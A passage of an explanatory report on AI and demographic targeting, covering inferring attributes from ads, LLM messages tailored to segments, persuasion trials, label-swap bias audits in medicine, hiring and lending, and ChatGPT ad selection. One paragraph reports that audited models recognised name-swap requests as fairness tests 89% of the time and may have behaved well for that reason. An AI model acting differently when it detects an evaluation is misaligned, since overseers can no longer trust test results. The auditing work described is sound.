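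Six people also guessed the attributes from the ads in 100 single sessions. They identified sex correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5 and 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With only 100 sessions, the difference between the people and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer Google model, did much better than the people on education (51% against 33.7%) and employment (53% against 37.8%). The people looked at the ads themselves while the models read descriptions, so the comparison isn't exact. The automated method was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than using human raters.

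Chen and colleagues worry most about browser extensions. Ad blockers and coupon finders often have permission to read the pages a person visits, so a dishonest developer could collect the ads on those pages and profile users without access to Facebook's data. Meta's limits on advertisers would not apply to that developer.

The study doesn't show how much of the information came from Facebook's delivery system. Advertisers could still choose the age and sex of their audience for most products, and those are the two attributes Gemini inferred best. Some ads may have revealed a user's age simply because the advertiser had asked for people of that age. The accuracy figures also combine ads from before and after the 2022 removals, so they can't show whether the removals made political or other sensitive attributes harder to infer. The volunteers used Facebook on desktop computers, and people who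 see ads mainly on their phones might be easier or harder to profile.

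## Messages written for a demographic segment

On Facebook, the delivery system selects who sees an ad, but the advertiser writes it. A language model can write a different message for each group. The prompt needs only a segment label, such as "women over 65". If the label is accurate, the average gap is simply D. The important questions are how differently the model writes for each group and whether anyone is worse off as a result.

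### Energy messages for men and women

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) compared the messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for different groups. Each prompt asked for a 50-word message encouraging a group to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each group combined a sex with an age band (18–24, 25–44, 45–64, or 65 and over).

The shorter prompts gave only the group and the position to argue for. Two sexes, four age bands and two positions produced 16 messages per model, or 48 in total. The longer prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. With five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy, that made 2 × 4 × 5 × 11 = 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in total.

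Islam only counted words from lists of stereotyped traits, because 48 messages were too few for most statistical tests. In all three models, words about assertiveness and ambition made up a larger share of the listed words in messages to men. Words about warmth, such as "caring", were more typical of messages to older people. In every model, the figures were higher for people aged 45 to 64 than for the over-65s, the group Islam singles out. Each model wrote only four short messages per age band, so a few words could change these results.

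The 1,320 longer messages are better evidence. GPT-4o used words such as "trailblazer", "adventure" and "smart" more often in messages to men, and words such as "comfort", "home" and "warm" more often in messages to women. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to anyone older.

### How the persuasion index works

Islam also scored how forcefully each of the longer messages was written, using a "Persuasion Bias Index":

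**index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands**

The agency score is (H − L) / (H + L), where H is the number of verbs that present someone as active and in control, and L is the number that present someone as passive. The certainty score uses the same formula, but H is the number of confident words, such as "will" and "must", and L is the number of hedging words, such as "might" and "could". Both scores range from −1 to 1.

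Suppose a message has three high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb, so its agency score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. It uses "will" twice and has no hedging words, which gives a certainty score of 1. Its two commands add 0.2, for a total of 1.7. Changing each "will" to "might" would lower the certainty score to −1 and the total to −0.3.

| Model | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | Index, women | Index, men | p-value for index gap |
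| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model treated men and women alike. Researchers usually call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. GPT-4o and Llama wrote significantly more forcefully to men than to women, but Mistral showed no significant gap.

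The certainty scores are more consistent across models. Messages to men scored 0.12 to 0.14 higher in all three, and each gap is significant. For GPT-4o, certainty and agency each account for about half of the gap in the overall index. Mistral's certainty gap was just as large, but its messages to women contained more commands and scored slightly higher on agency, which offset about half of the certainty gap in the overall index.

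Age made no consistent difference to the index. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest when writing to people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral when writing to people over 65. This doesn't fit Islam's summary that messages to younger people tend to be more assertive.

The word lists are also crude. They count "can" as a hedge, so a message to women in the Southwest that included "Together, we can power progress" got the lowest possible certainty score, although few readers would find it hesitant. Some of the certainty gap may therefore come from messages to women using more "we can" slogans. Another message, to older men, got the highest possible agency score, apparently because the software counted the noun "storms" as a forceful verb.

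Islam acknowledges that the index measures wording, not its effect on readers. The index also doesn't show which group is better off. If the product is bad, the men whom GPT-4o addressed more forcefully are under more pressure to buy it.

### Slogans for a savings product

In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) asked ChatGPT to advertise "a savings product" to 16 groups defined by sex, age, marital status, income or education, and to "any individual" as a baseline. They collected about 100 slogans for each of the 17 audiences, or 1,700 in total.

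One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", while one for women began "Savings made beautiful." A slogan for people over 40 mentioned their "golden years", and one for people earning more than $250,000 offered an "Elite Savings Solution".

The researchers counted words from four lists (empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation) and converted the counts into "relative bias" percentages. On empowerment, messages written for women scored 14.0%, compared with 3.5% for men. The scores were 8.1% for divorced people and 1.0% for married people, and 8.6% for people with only a high school education and 1.7% for people with a PhD.

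These percentages are hard to trust. The women's score is four times the men's on all four lists, and the scores of the three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2 on all four. Separate counts of different words would almost never produce identical ratios. The paper also contradicts itself on financial words. In its table, women score higher than men and low earners score higher than high earners, but its discussion of the statistical tests reverses both comparisons. The sample slogans are better evidence that the label changed the writing, although the paper prints only one per group.

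### When different wording does harm

Both audits kept the offer the same. Islam fixed the position that each message had to support, and Yilmaz and Ashqar's prompts gave no interest rate. The audits could therefore detect differences in tone, but not whether one group got a worse deal.

Suppose a bank has a new savings account that pays 4% and an old one that pays 1%. It asks a model to write a message to each customer segment.

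Tailoring is harmless when each reader gets a relevant example and nobody loses anything. For example, the model might mention saving for a first home to customers in their twenties and topping up a pension to customers in their sixties, while both messages describe the 4% account and link to the same page. A generic message isn't necessarily fairer, since its examples may suit the majority and leave everyone else to work out whether the account is for them.

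Stereotyping also leaves the offer unchanged, but the wording implies something demeaning or limiting about the group. "Savings made beautiful" is a mild case. It would be worse if the model explained what interest is in messages to women but not in messages to men. One such message does little damage, but many banks may use the same model, and their customers could read the same stereotype repeatedly.

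A model can withhold information by, for example, telling younger customers about the 4% account and older customers only about the 1% account, because the bank knows older customers rarely switch. Every sentence can be true and polite. An older customer who puts $10,000 in the worse account earns $300 a year less, so D is $300, but an index that counts verbs and hedges would not detect the problem. Withholding can also happen by accident. A 50-word message has room for only a few features, and a model that chooses them by age might tell younger customers about the interest rate and older customers about "peace of mind".

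A message exploits a group when it uses something that makes the group worse at judging the offer. Suppose the bank wants recently widowed women over 70 to lock their money away for ten years. The model writes that their husbands would have wanted them to be safe and falsely claims that the offer ends tonight. A message explaining to the same women how to move a joint account into one name could be harmless tailoring. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the message would still work on a reader who had time to think and knew why the bank had chosen those words.

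Wording messages differently for a group is clearly discriminatory when the group gets worse terms, is told less about the terms, or faces pressure designed to impair its judgement, which some laws forbid. Stereotyping is harder to classify because it may not lose anyone money. To check whether messages to some groups leave out information, an auditor would have to give the model a full list of products and prices, swap the group label, and compare the facts in each message.

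### The debate experiment and its correction

The harm done by stereotyped or exploitative wording depends partly on whether it persuades people. A widely cited experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that tailoring makes a model much more persuasive. In 600 short online debates, 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

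When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

However, the 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9% higher than a human's, though that difference could be chance. The facts raised them by another 48.7%:

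**1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81**

The 48.7% figure is the estimated effect of tailoring. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but in September 2026 the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The p-value was 0.07, not 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the data are compatible with tailoring having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds.

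*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the month after the correction, still cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as evidence that personalisation is decisive. It says the comparison was with a persuader who lacked personal data, but leaves out that this persuader was human.

### Larger trials against a generic message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailored messages on 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote the 200-word messages, which covered four political issues. Some people read a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party. Others read a generic message, a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or nothing.

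On average, tailored messages raised support for the position by 4.83 percentage points, generic ones by 6.20 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but generic messages did significantly better than wrongly tailored ones. Tailoring messages to nine attributes worked no better than tailoring them to one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written off-putting messages by treating everyone in a group as its typical member. If so, a stereotype can demean people without persuading them. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that their result doesn't rule out effective tailoring by AI.

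The earlier test used the version of GPT-4 available in July 2023. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 19 models, including GPT-4.5, and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to a model about one of 707 political issues for an average of about nine minutes. Personalising the conversation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point.

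By comparison, telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.29. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The 0.43 points reflect more than demographic labels. One of the three personalising methods gave the model no demographic facts, only the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The other two combined such opinions with nine demographic and political facts. A label such as "woman over 65" contains much less information than the model received under any of these methods, so it might be expected to add even less.

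Evidence from advertising supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people chose AI-written ads tailored to their personality about as often as ads written by humans (51.1% against 48.9%). When the AI used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, people chose its ads 59.1% of the time. The researchers didn't test tailored ads against generic ones.

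### Charity appeals for 24 segments

The closest test of segment labels is *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), which divided people in the United States into 24 segments by age, sex, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers received a short description of a segment, such as "young, female, religious, left-wing", and wrote posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant saw three posts by GPT-4.5 and three by human writers. Each set of three included a generic post, one written for the participant's own segment and one written for a different segment. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

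In the first study, with 658 people, posts for the right segment raised no more than generic ones, and posts for the wrong segment raised less. In the second, with 642 people, posts for the right segment received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and posts for the wrong segment 11.0%. Correctly tailored posts therefore raised about a quarter of a cent, or 23%, more than generic ones. Because the bonus was fixed, some of this money might otherwise have gone to the other charities on the page.

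It's also unclear how much of the gain was due to the model. The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but replaced the human writers with people who wrote for their own segment. Its participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and posts GPT-4.5 wrote for the wrong segment less persuasive (4.55).

### Why the results differ

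These results conflict less than they seem to. The corrected debate experiment is too imprecise to rule out the small effects found in the larger trials. The trials also measured different outcomes, such as opinions and donations, and a person who shifts a few points on an opinion scale may not give any money. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that tailoring needs richer information, such as personality traits or moral values, which would help explain why demographic facts add so little.

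On average, a message tailored to a person's actual demographic is probably little more persuasive than a good generic one. Tailoring to the wrong demographic can backfire, so companies that guess their customers' segments risk making their messages less persuasive.

A small gain can still be worthwhile because a model can write 24 versions of a message at almost no cost. If tailoring raised the share of recipients who buy a product from 2.0% to 2.1%, a company that wrote to a million people would gain 1,000 customers.

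The trials also provide little evidence about the two most harmful practices, withholding and exploitation. Withholding doesn't require persuasive writing, because customers can't choose an account they never hear about. The researchers tested arguments about public issues and appeals for cancer charities, but not exploitative messages such as false deadlines aimed at the bereaved. Hackenburg and Margetts did find that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. But age was the only one of the six characteristics they checked that made a significant difference, so the result could be a coincidence.

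## Decisions and advice that change with a group label

The audits of savings slogans and energy messages kept the offer the same for everyone. But a company can also use a language model to set the offer, the price or the treatment, and these can differ between groups even when the wording doesn't. Researchers test for such differences with label-swap audits. They give a model the same case several times, changing only the group label or another cue to the person's group, and compare the outputs.

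### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests whether the insurer's model treats old customers differently. The auditor writes a short letter asking to pay a premium late, leaves out all identifiers, and adds either "The customer is 75" or "The customer is 35". The model must choose between the free extension and the instalment plan with $100 in fees. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the auditor runs each version 500 times.

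Say the model picks the plan 210 times for the 75-year-old (42%) and 150 times for the 35-year-old (30%). The average gap, D × (t − f), is $100 × (0.42 − 0.30) = $12. The standard error, which measures how much a difference like this typically varies by chance, is

**√(0.42 × 0.58 / 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 500) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points**

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so here it runs from 6 to 18 points. With the same percentages but only 50 runs of each version, the interval would run from −7 to 31 points, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

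More runs make the answer more precise for this letter but say nothing about other letters, so auditors use many cases. Some also turn the randomness down to zero, ask about each version once, and look at the pairs where the two answers differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with pairs of job candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it offered a phone interview only to the White-named candidate, and in 443 only to the Black-named one. The gap is

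**(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points**

with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements should have split about evenly.

Two mistakes can lead auditors to find bias that isn't there. One is to count every changed answer as an effect of the label. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when researchers ran an identical prompt again. The other mistake is to make many comparisons and report only the striking ones. Among 1,000 comparisons with no real difference, about 50 will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance, so careful auditors apply a stricter one.

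### Medical recommendations by patient group

One of the largest medical audits, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and recommended no further tests more often for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models were more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

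Some of the same researchers then ran a smaller audit of stomach and bowel complaints, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten models 100 cases, each in 33 labelled versions and one unlabelled version, and asked four questions about each version, for 136,000 answers in total. The clearest differences were in referrals for mental health care. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds of a referral were 49% higher for low-income patients (95% confidence interval 21% to 82%), 48% higher for unemployed patients and 63% higher for Black homeless patients. For a model that referred 20% of unlabelled patients, 49% higher odds would mean referring about 27% of patients labelled low-income.

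A referral isn't necessarily bad for the patient. Poor and homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, so a doctor might reasonably ask about it. But a doctor who expects a psychological cause may stop looking for a physical one.

Young and Matthews studied pain treatment, where human doctors have a record of unequal treatment. They cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. They tested 17 models in 24 set-ups on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which the prompt either stated outright or suggested only through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests, and the models' pain ratings for any two groups differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

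The opioid results are less reassuring. In a preliminary experiment with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 points, larger than the 11-point gap among human patients. Other models may also behave differently. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models and reports that one, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women.

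The null result on pain is compatible with the gastroenterology audit because Young and Matthews didn't test poverty, homelessness or transgender identity, where that audit found its clearest differences. They also cite an audit of emergency triage in which models made harmful changes to patients' priority in response to homelessness and psychiatric history, but not race or insurance status. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and sex and paid less attention to poverty, although none of these audits tested that explanation.

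The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### Hiring and lending

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives the results for five, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White-named or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
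| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Every tested model released since 2024 either favoured Black-named candidates or showed no clear difference. The largest racial gap in the audit was 3.01 points in favour of Black-named candidates, from a small Llama model, and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. That is plausible, but their older generation consists of one 2023 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

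In a 2023 audit, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make yes-or-no decisions in 70 kinds of hypothetical case, such as whether to approve a loan. The model tended to favour women and non-white people, groups that usually face discrimination, but disfavoured people over 60. Simple instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the gaps.

Later evidence on such instructions is mixed. UCSF says the instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the emergency department audit. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a hiring experiment in which the instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

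Keita and colleagues found the opposite gap when they asked models about pay. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, with the same work history, education and skills but different cues to sex and ethnicity. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received estimates that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690 a year.

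The models may have been predicting what employers pay men and women rather than recommending salaries, but an employer who used the estimates to set salaries would still underpay women.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, consumer loans and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and changed only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction. When the models ranked several job candidates together, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any effect of race.

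The models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them a request to rank four applicants who were identical except for their names, and asked what the request was for. The models' answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, and only 2% of the models' unprompted explanations then mentioned fairness. They still found no clear racial gap. For job candidates, their estimates were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but for loans and triage they were not.

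### The label and the person behind it

If a prompt contains both a group label and information about an individual, the model might rely on either. Wang, Shan and Ku measured this with simulated survey answers, which market researchers now buy as a cheaper substitute for asking real people. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), they gave models a person's demographic profile and eight of that person's real survey answers, then asked the models to predict the person's answers to other questions. One of their two surveys was a Pew Research Center poll about economic inequality, from which they used 1,000 respondents.

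They then shuffled the profiles, so that each person's answers appeared next to someone else's age, income, religion and other attributes. A model that relied mainly on the earlier answers should still have produced differences between people's real groups. In the Pew poll, the median of eleven openly available models reproduced only 12% of the real group differences when the researchers sorted the predictions by people's true attributes, compared with 36% when they sorted them by the profile in the prompt.

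In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. With the profiles shuffled, the predictions for these two income groups differed by 51 points when people were grouped by the income in their prompt, and by 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income.

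The eight answers contained more information about the person than the models used. A simple statistical model, trained on other people's survey responses and given the same shuffled profiles, reproduced 27% of the differences between people's true groups.

The models also drew some false conclusions from the labels. Even with the correct profiles, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

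Predicting survey answers differs from deciding how to treat someone. Still, the experiment suggests that if the insurer attached the label "woman over 65 on a low income" to an anonymous letter, the model might give the label more weight than the letter's contents.

### Dialect, education and other cues

A model can also respond to a person's group when nobody has stated it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. They paired tweets in the dialect with standard American English versions that had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They measured which words 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with the speaker of each version. Comparing unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

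When GPT-4 was asked directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". When it was given only text in African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Training with human feedback had improved the models' answers to direct questions about Black people, but had no clear effect on their responses to the dialect.

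The researchers then gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard English.

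Deciding a court case from a tweet is unrealistic, and all of these models are now old. But the audits of newer models by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran used names rather than dialect, so they don't show whether the problem with dialect has gone away.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) found that models gave less accurate and less truthful answers when a description of the person asking suggested less education or weaker English. Some answers were condescending or mocked the way the person spoke. The study used invented descriptions and did not measure the effects on real users. The result is still worrying because people with less education may find it harder to notice a wrong answer.

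In the salary experiment, Keita and colleagues independently varied two cues to sex on 300 résumés. The obvious cue was a heading with a name, a title and pronouns. The subtler cue was a description of the candidate in stereotyped words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The male heading raised it in four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Removing names and pronouns would therefore have left a substantial part of the gap in place. The exact share depends on how strongly stereotyped the added words were, and real applicants may describe themselves less predictably.

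But a model that can infer someone's background doesn't always act on it. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of résumés for jobs in Sydney, all without names and with identical language skills. The only cues to background were in a section about activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background, such as Chinese, Indian or First Nations, 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were most obvious, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were faintest.

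Even so, any consistent difference in the suitability scores of minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because every candidate met all the essential requirements and most of the models shortlisted everybody. Borderline candidates would give a model more opportunity to discriminate.

Chen and Xiao also show how an audit can produce a false alarm. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared in one comparison to be chosen only 39% as often as Anglo candidates. Most of the models were favouring whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

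### When a difference is justified

Some differences in advice between groups are medically justified. A doctor should consider pregnancy before ordering an abdominal CT scan for a 30-year-old woman, and the same chest pain is more worrying in a man of 70 than in a man of 20. A model that gave both men the same advice would pass a label-swap audit on age but could harm the older man. Income is harder to defend as a reason for choosing a scan because it doesn't change what the scan would show, although a doctor might consider whether the patient can afford it.

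An audit that only counts changed answers cannot distinguish justified differences from unjustified ones. Auditors also need to know how much a piece of information should affect the answer. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, built an artificial task in which they knew this exactly.

In one experiment, language models read about two simulated patients and decided which one to treat first. Each patient belonged to one of two groups, which the prompt never mentioned. Some of the numbers describing a patient predicted how ill the patient was. Others were proxies for group membership. Their values tended to differ between the groups but, in the main test, were unrelated to illness. The prompt also included 80 example patients with their true risk scores, so a model could in principle learn to ignore the proxies.

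The researchers then replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much more often the model put that patient first. The correct difference was zero, and a standard statistical method trained on the same 80 examples averaged zero. The table gives the models' differences in percentage points for three ways of displaying the same proxies.

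| Model | Numbers | "Level 1" to "level 4" | Arbitrary letter codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The models apparently treated a higher number or level as a sign of greater need. The effect was smaller in every model with letter codes, which have no obvious order, although for DeepSeek the difference between levels and codes could be due to chance. This matters because companies often store information as ordered scales, such as credit tiers, income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores, and many of these differ between groups.

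Wu and Xiao then gradually made the proxies informative, which raised the statistical method's result from 0 to 23 points. The language models' results barely changed. DeepSeek's result was 24 points when the proxies were uninformative and 21 points when they justified about 23. An ordinary audit would have reported nearly the same effect in both cases, even though the first was an error and the second was about right.

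The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real hospital records, asking it to decide which of two discharged patients to call first. When they replaced a patient's type of insurance and source of admission with values drawn from those of another racial group, the model's choices changed by only about 0.2 points on average. In a separate test, they changed the insurer from a private company to Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Under the scoring rule they set, this justified a change of 10.4 points, but the model's choices changed by 40.3 points. The model could clearly overreact to a patient's insurance, even though it produced no clear racial gap in the first test.

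### Deleting the label or keeping it

Critics argue that deleting group labels before a model receives the data will not remedy different treatment, because proxies will continue to produce it, and that nobody will be able to measure it without the labels.

Strong evidence shows that proxies can replace a label. Facebook's Special Ad Audiences remained heavily skewed by sex after the company stopped using sex to build them. Wu and Xiao's models favoured members of one hidden group without receiving the label. Hofmann and colleagues' models treated speakers differently based on dialect alone.

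Deleting a label can still help, because models often react to the label itself. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed an attribute from the profiles in their survey experiment, the models reproduced a smaller share of the real differences between the groups it defines. That share fell by 7.6 to 14.0 percentage points, compared with at most 2.5 points for attributes that stayed in. After they removed religion, the median language model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%, while the statistical model still reproduced half of them from the remaining information. The language models mostly failed to reconstruct the deleted information. Chen and Xiao's models did reconstruct deleted information, but their scores barely changed.

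Whether deletion works therefore depends on the model and the task, and a company has to measure the result. That is harder without labels. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 customers are over 65, and its model puts them on the instalment plan 12 points more often than younger customers. An auditor who has no ages must guess them from the letters. If the auditor correctly picks out 160 of the older customers and wrongly picks out 80 younger ones, then 67% of the customers in the "old" pile really are old, as are 5% of those in the other pile. The auditor will measure a gap of only

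**12 × (0.667 − 0.053) ≈ 7.4 points**

assuming that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions. With worse guesses, the gap could vanish into the noise.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by auditing with invented cases, which need no customer data. But the auditor has to know which cues to include. In one of Wu and Xiao's tests, an audit that left out the proxies understated their effect by about 14 points.

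It is usually better to withhold the label from the model but let the auditor keep it. Wang, Shan and Ku make this point about surveys, where researchers can compare the answers of religious groups without telling the model anyone's religion. An insurer could do the same with age. This would not work for a hospital model that needs a patient's age and sex to give safe advice, so the hospital would have to check whether differences in advice between groups are medically justified.

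To audit whether it treats groups fairly, a company may have to keep group labels that make its customers easier to identify. In the Pew poll, four demographic facts alone singled out 0.1% of the respondents and eight of their survey answers alone singled out 18%, but together they singled out 90%.

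## Advertising in ChatGPT

The researchers in those audits wrote the cases themselves, whereas ChatGPT users describe their own circumstances. Since February 2026, OpenAI has sold ads matched to what users write. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

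### Who sees ads and what selects them

Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, only people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, may see them. Temporary Chats have no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits. OpenAI also shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts partly by predicting age from signals such as when people use ChatGPT and which topics they discuss, so attribute inference serves as a safeguard here.

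An advertiser supplies the ad and a maximum bid, and can add "context hints", which describe in ordinary words the conversations where the product might be relevant. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains that the system considers these hints along with the ad's text, its landing page, and the context and intent of the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants across several turns. A context hint can therefore work like a label for an audience segment, with OpenAI's software deciding who fits it.

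OpenAI then holds what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, which may differ from OpenAI's, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a supermarket bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The scores are 2.7 and 2.0, so the meal-kit company wins and pays

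**2.0 / 0.9 ≈ $2.22**

An ad that fits the conversation closely can beat a higher bid, which rewards advertisers for matching what people reveal.

### Past chats, memory and Europe

Reports differ on whether earlier conversations affect the ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote in late August that past chats did not yet affect them, and that OpenAI would ask users before personalising ads. But OpenAI's February announcement of the US launch, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), already listed past chats among the information the company used to choose ads.

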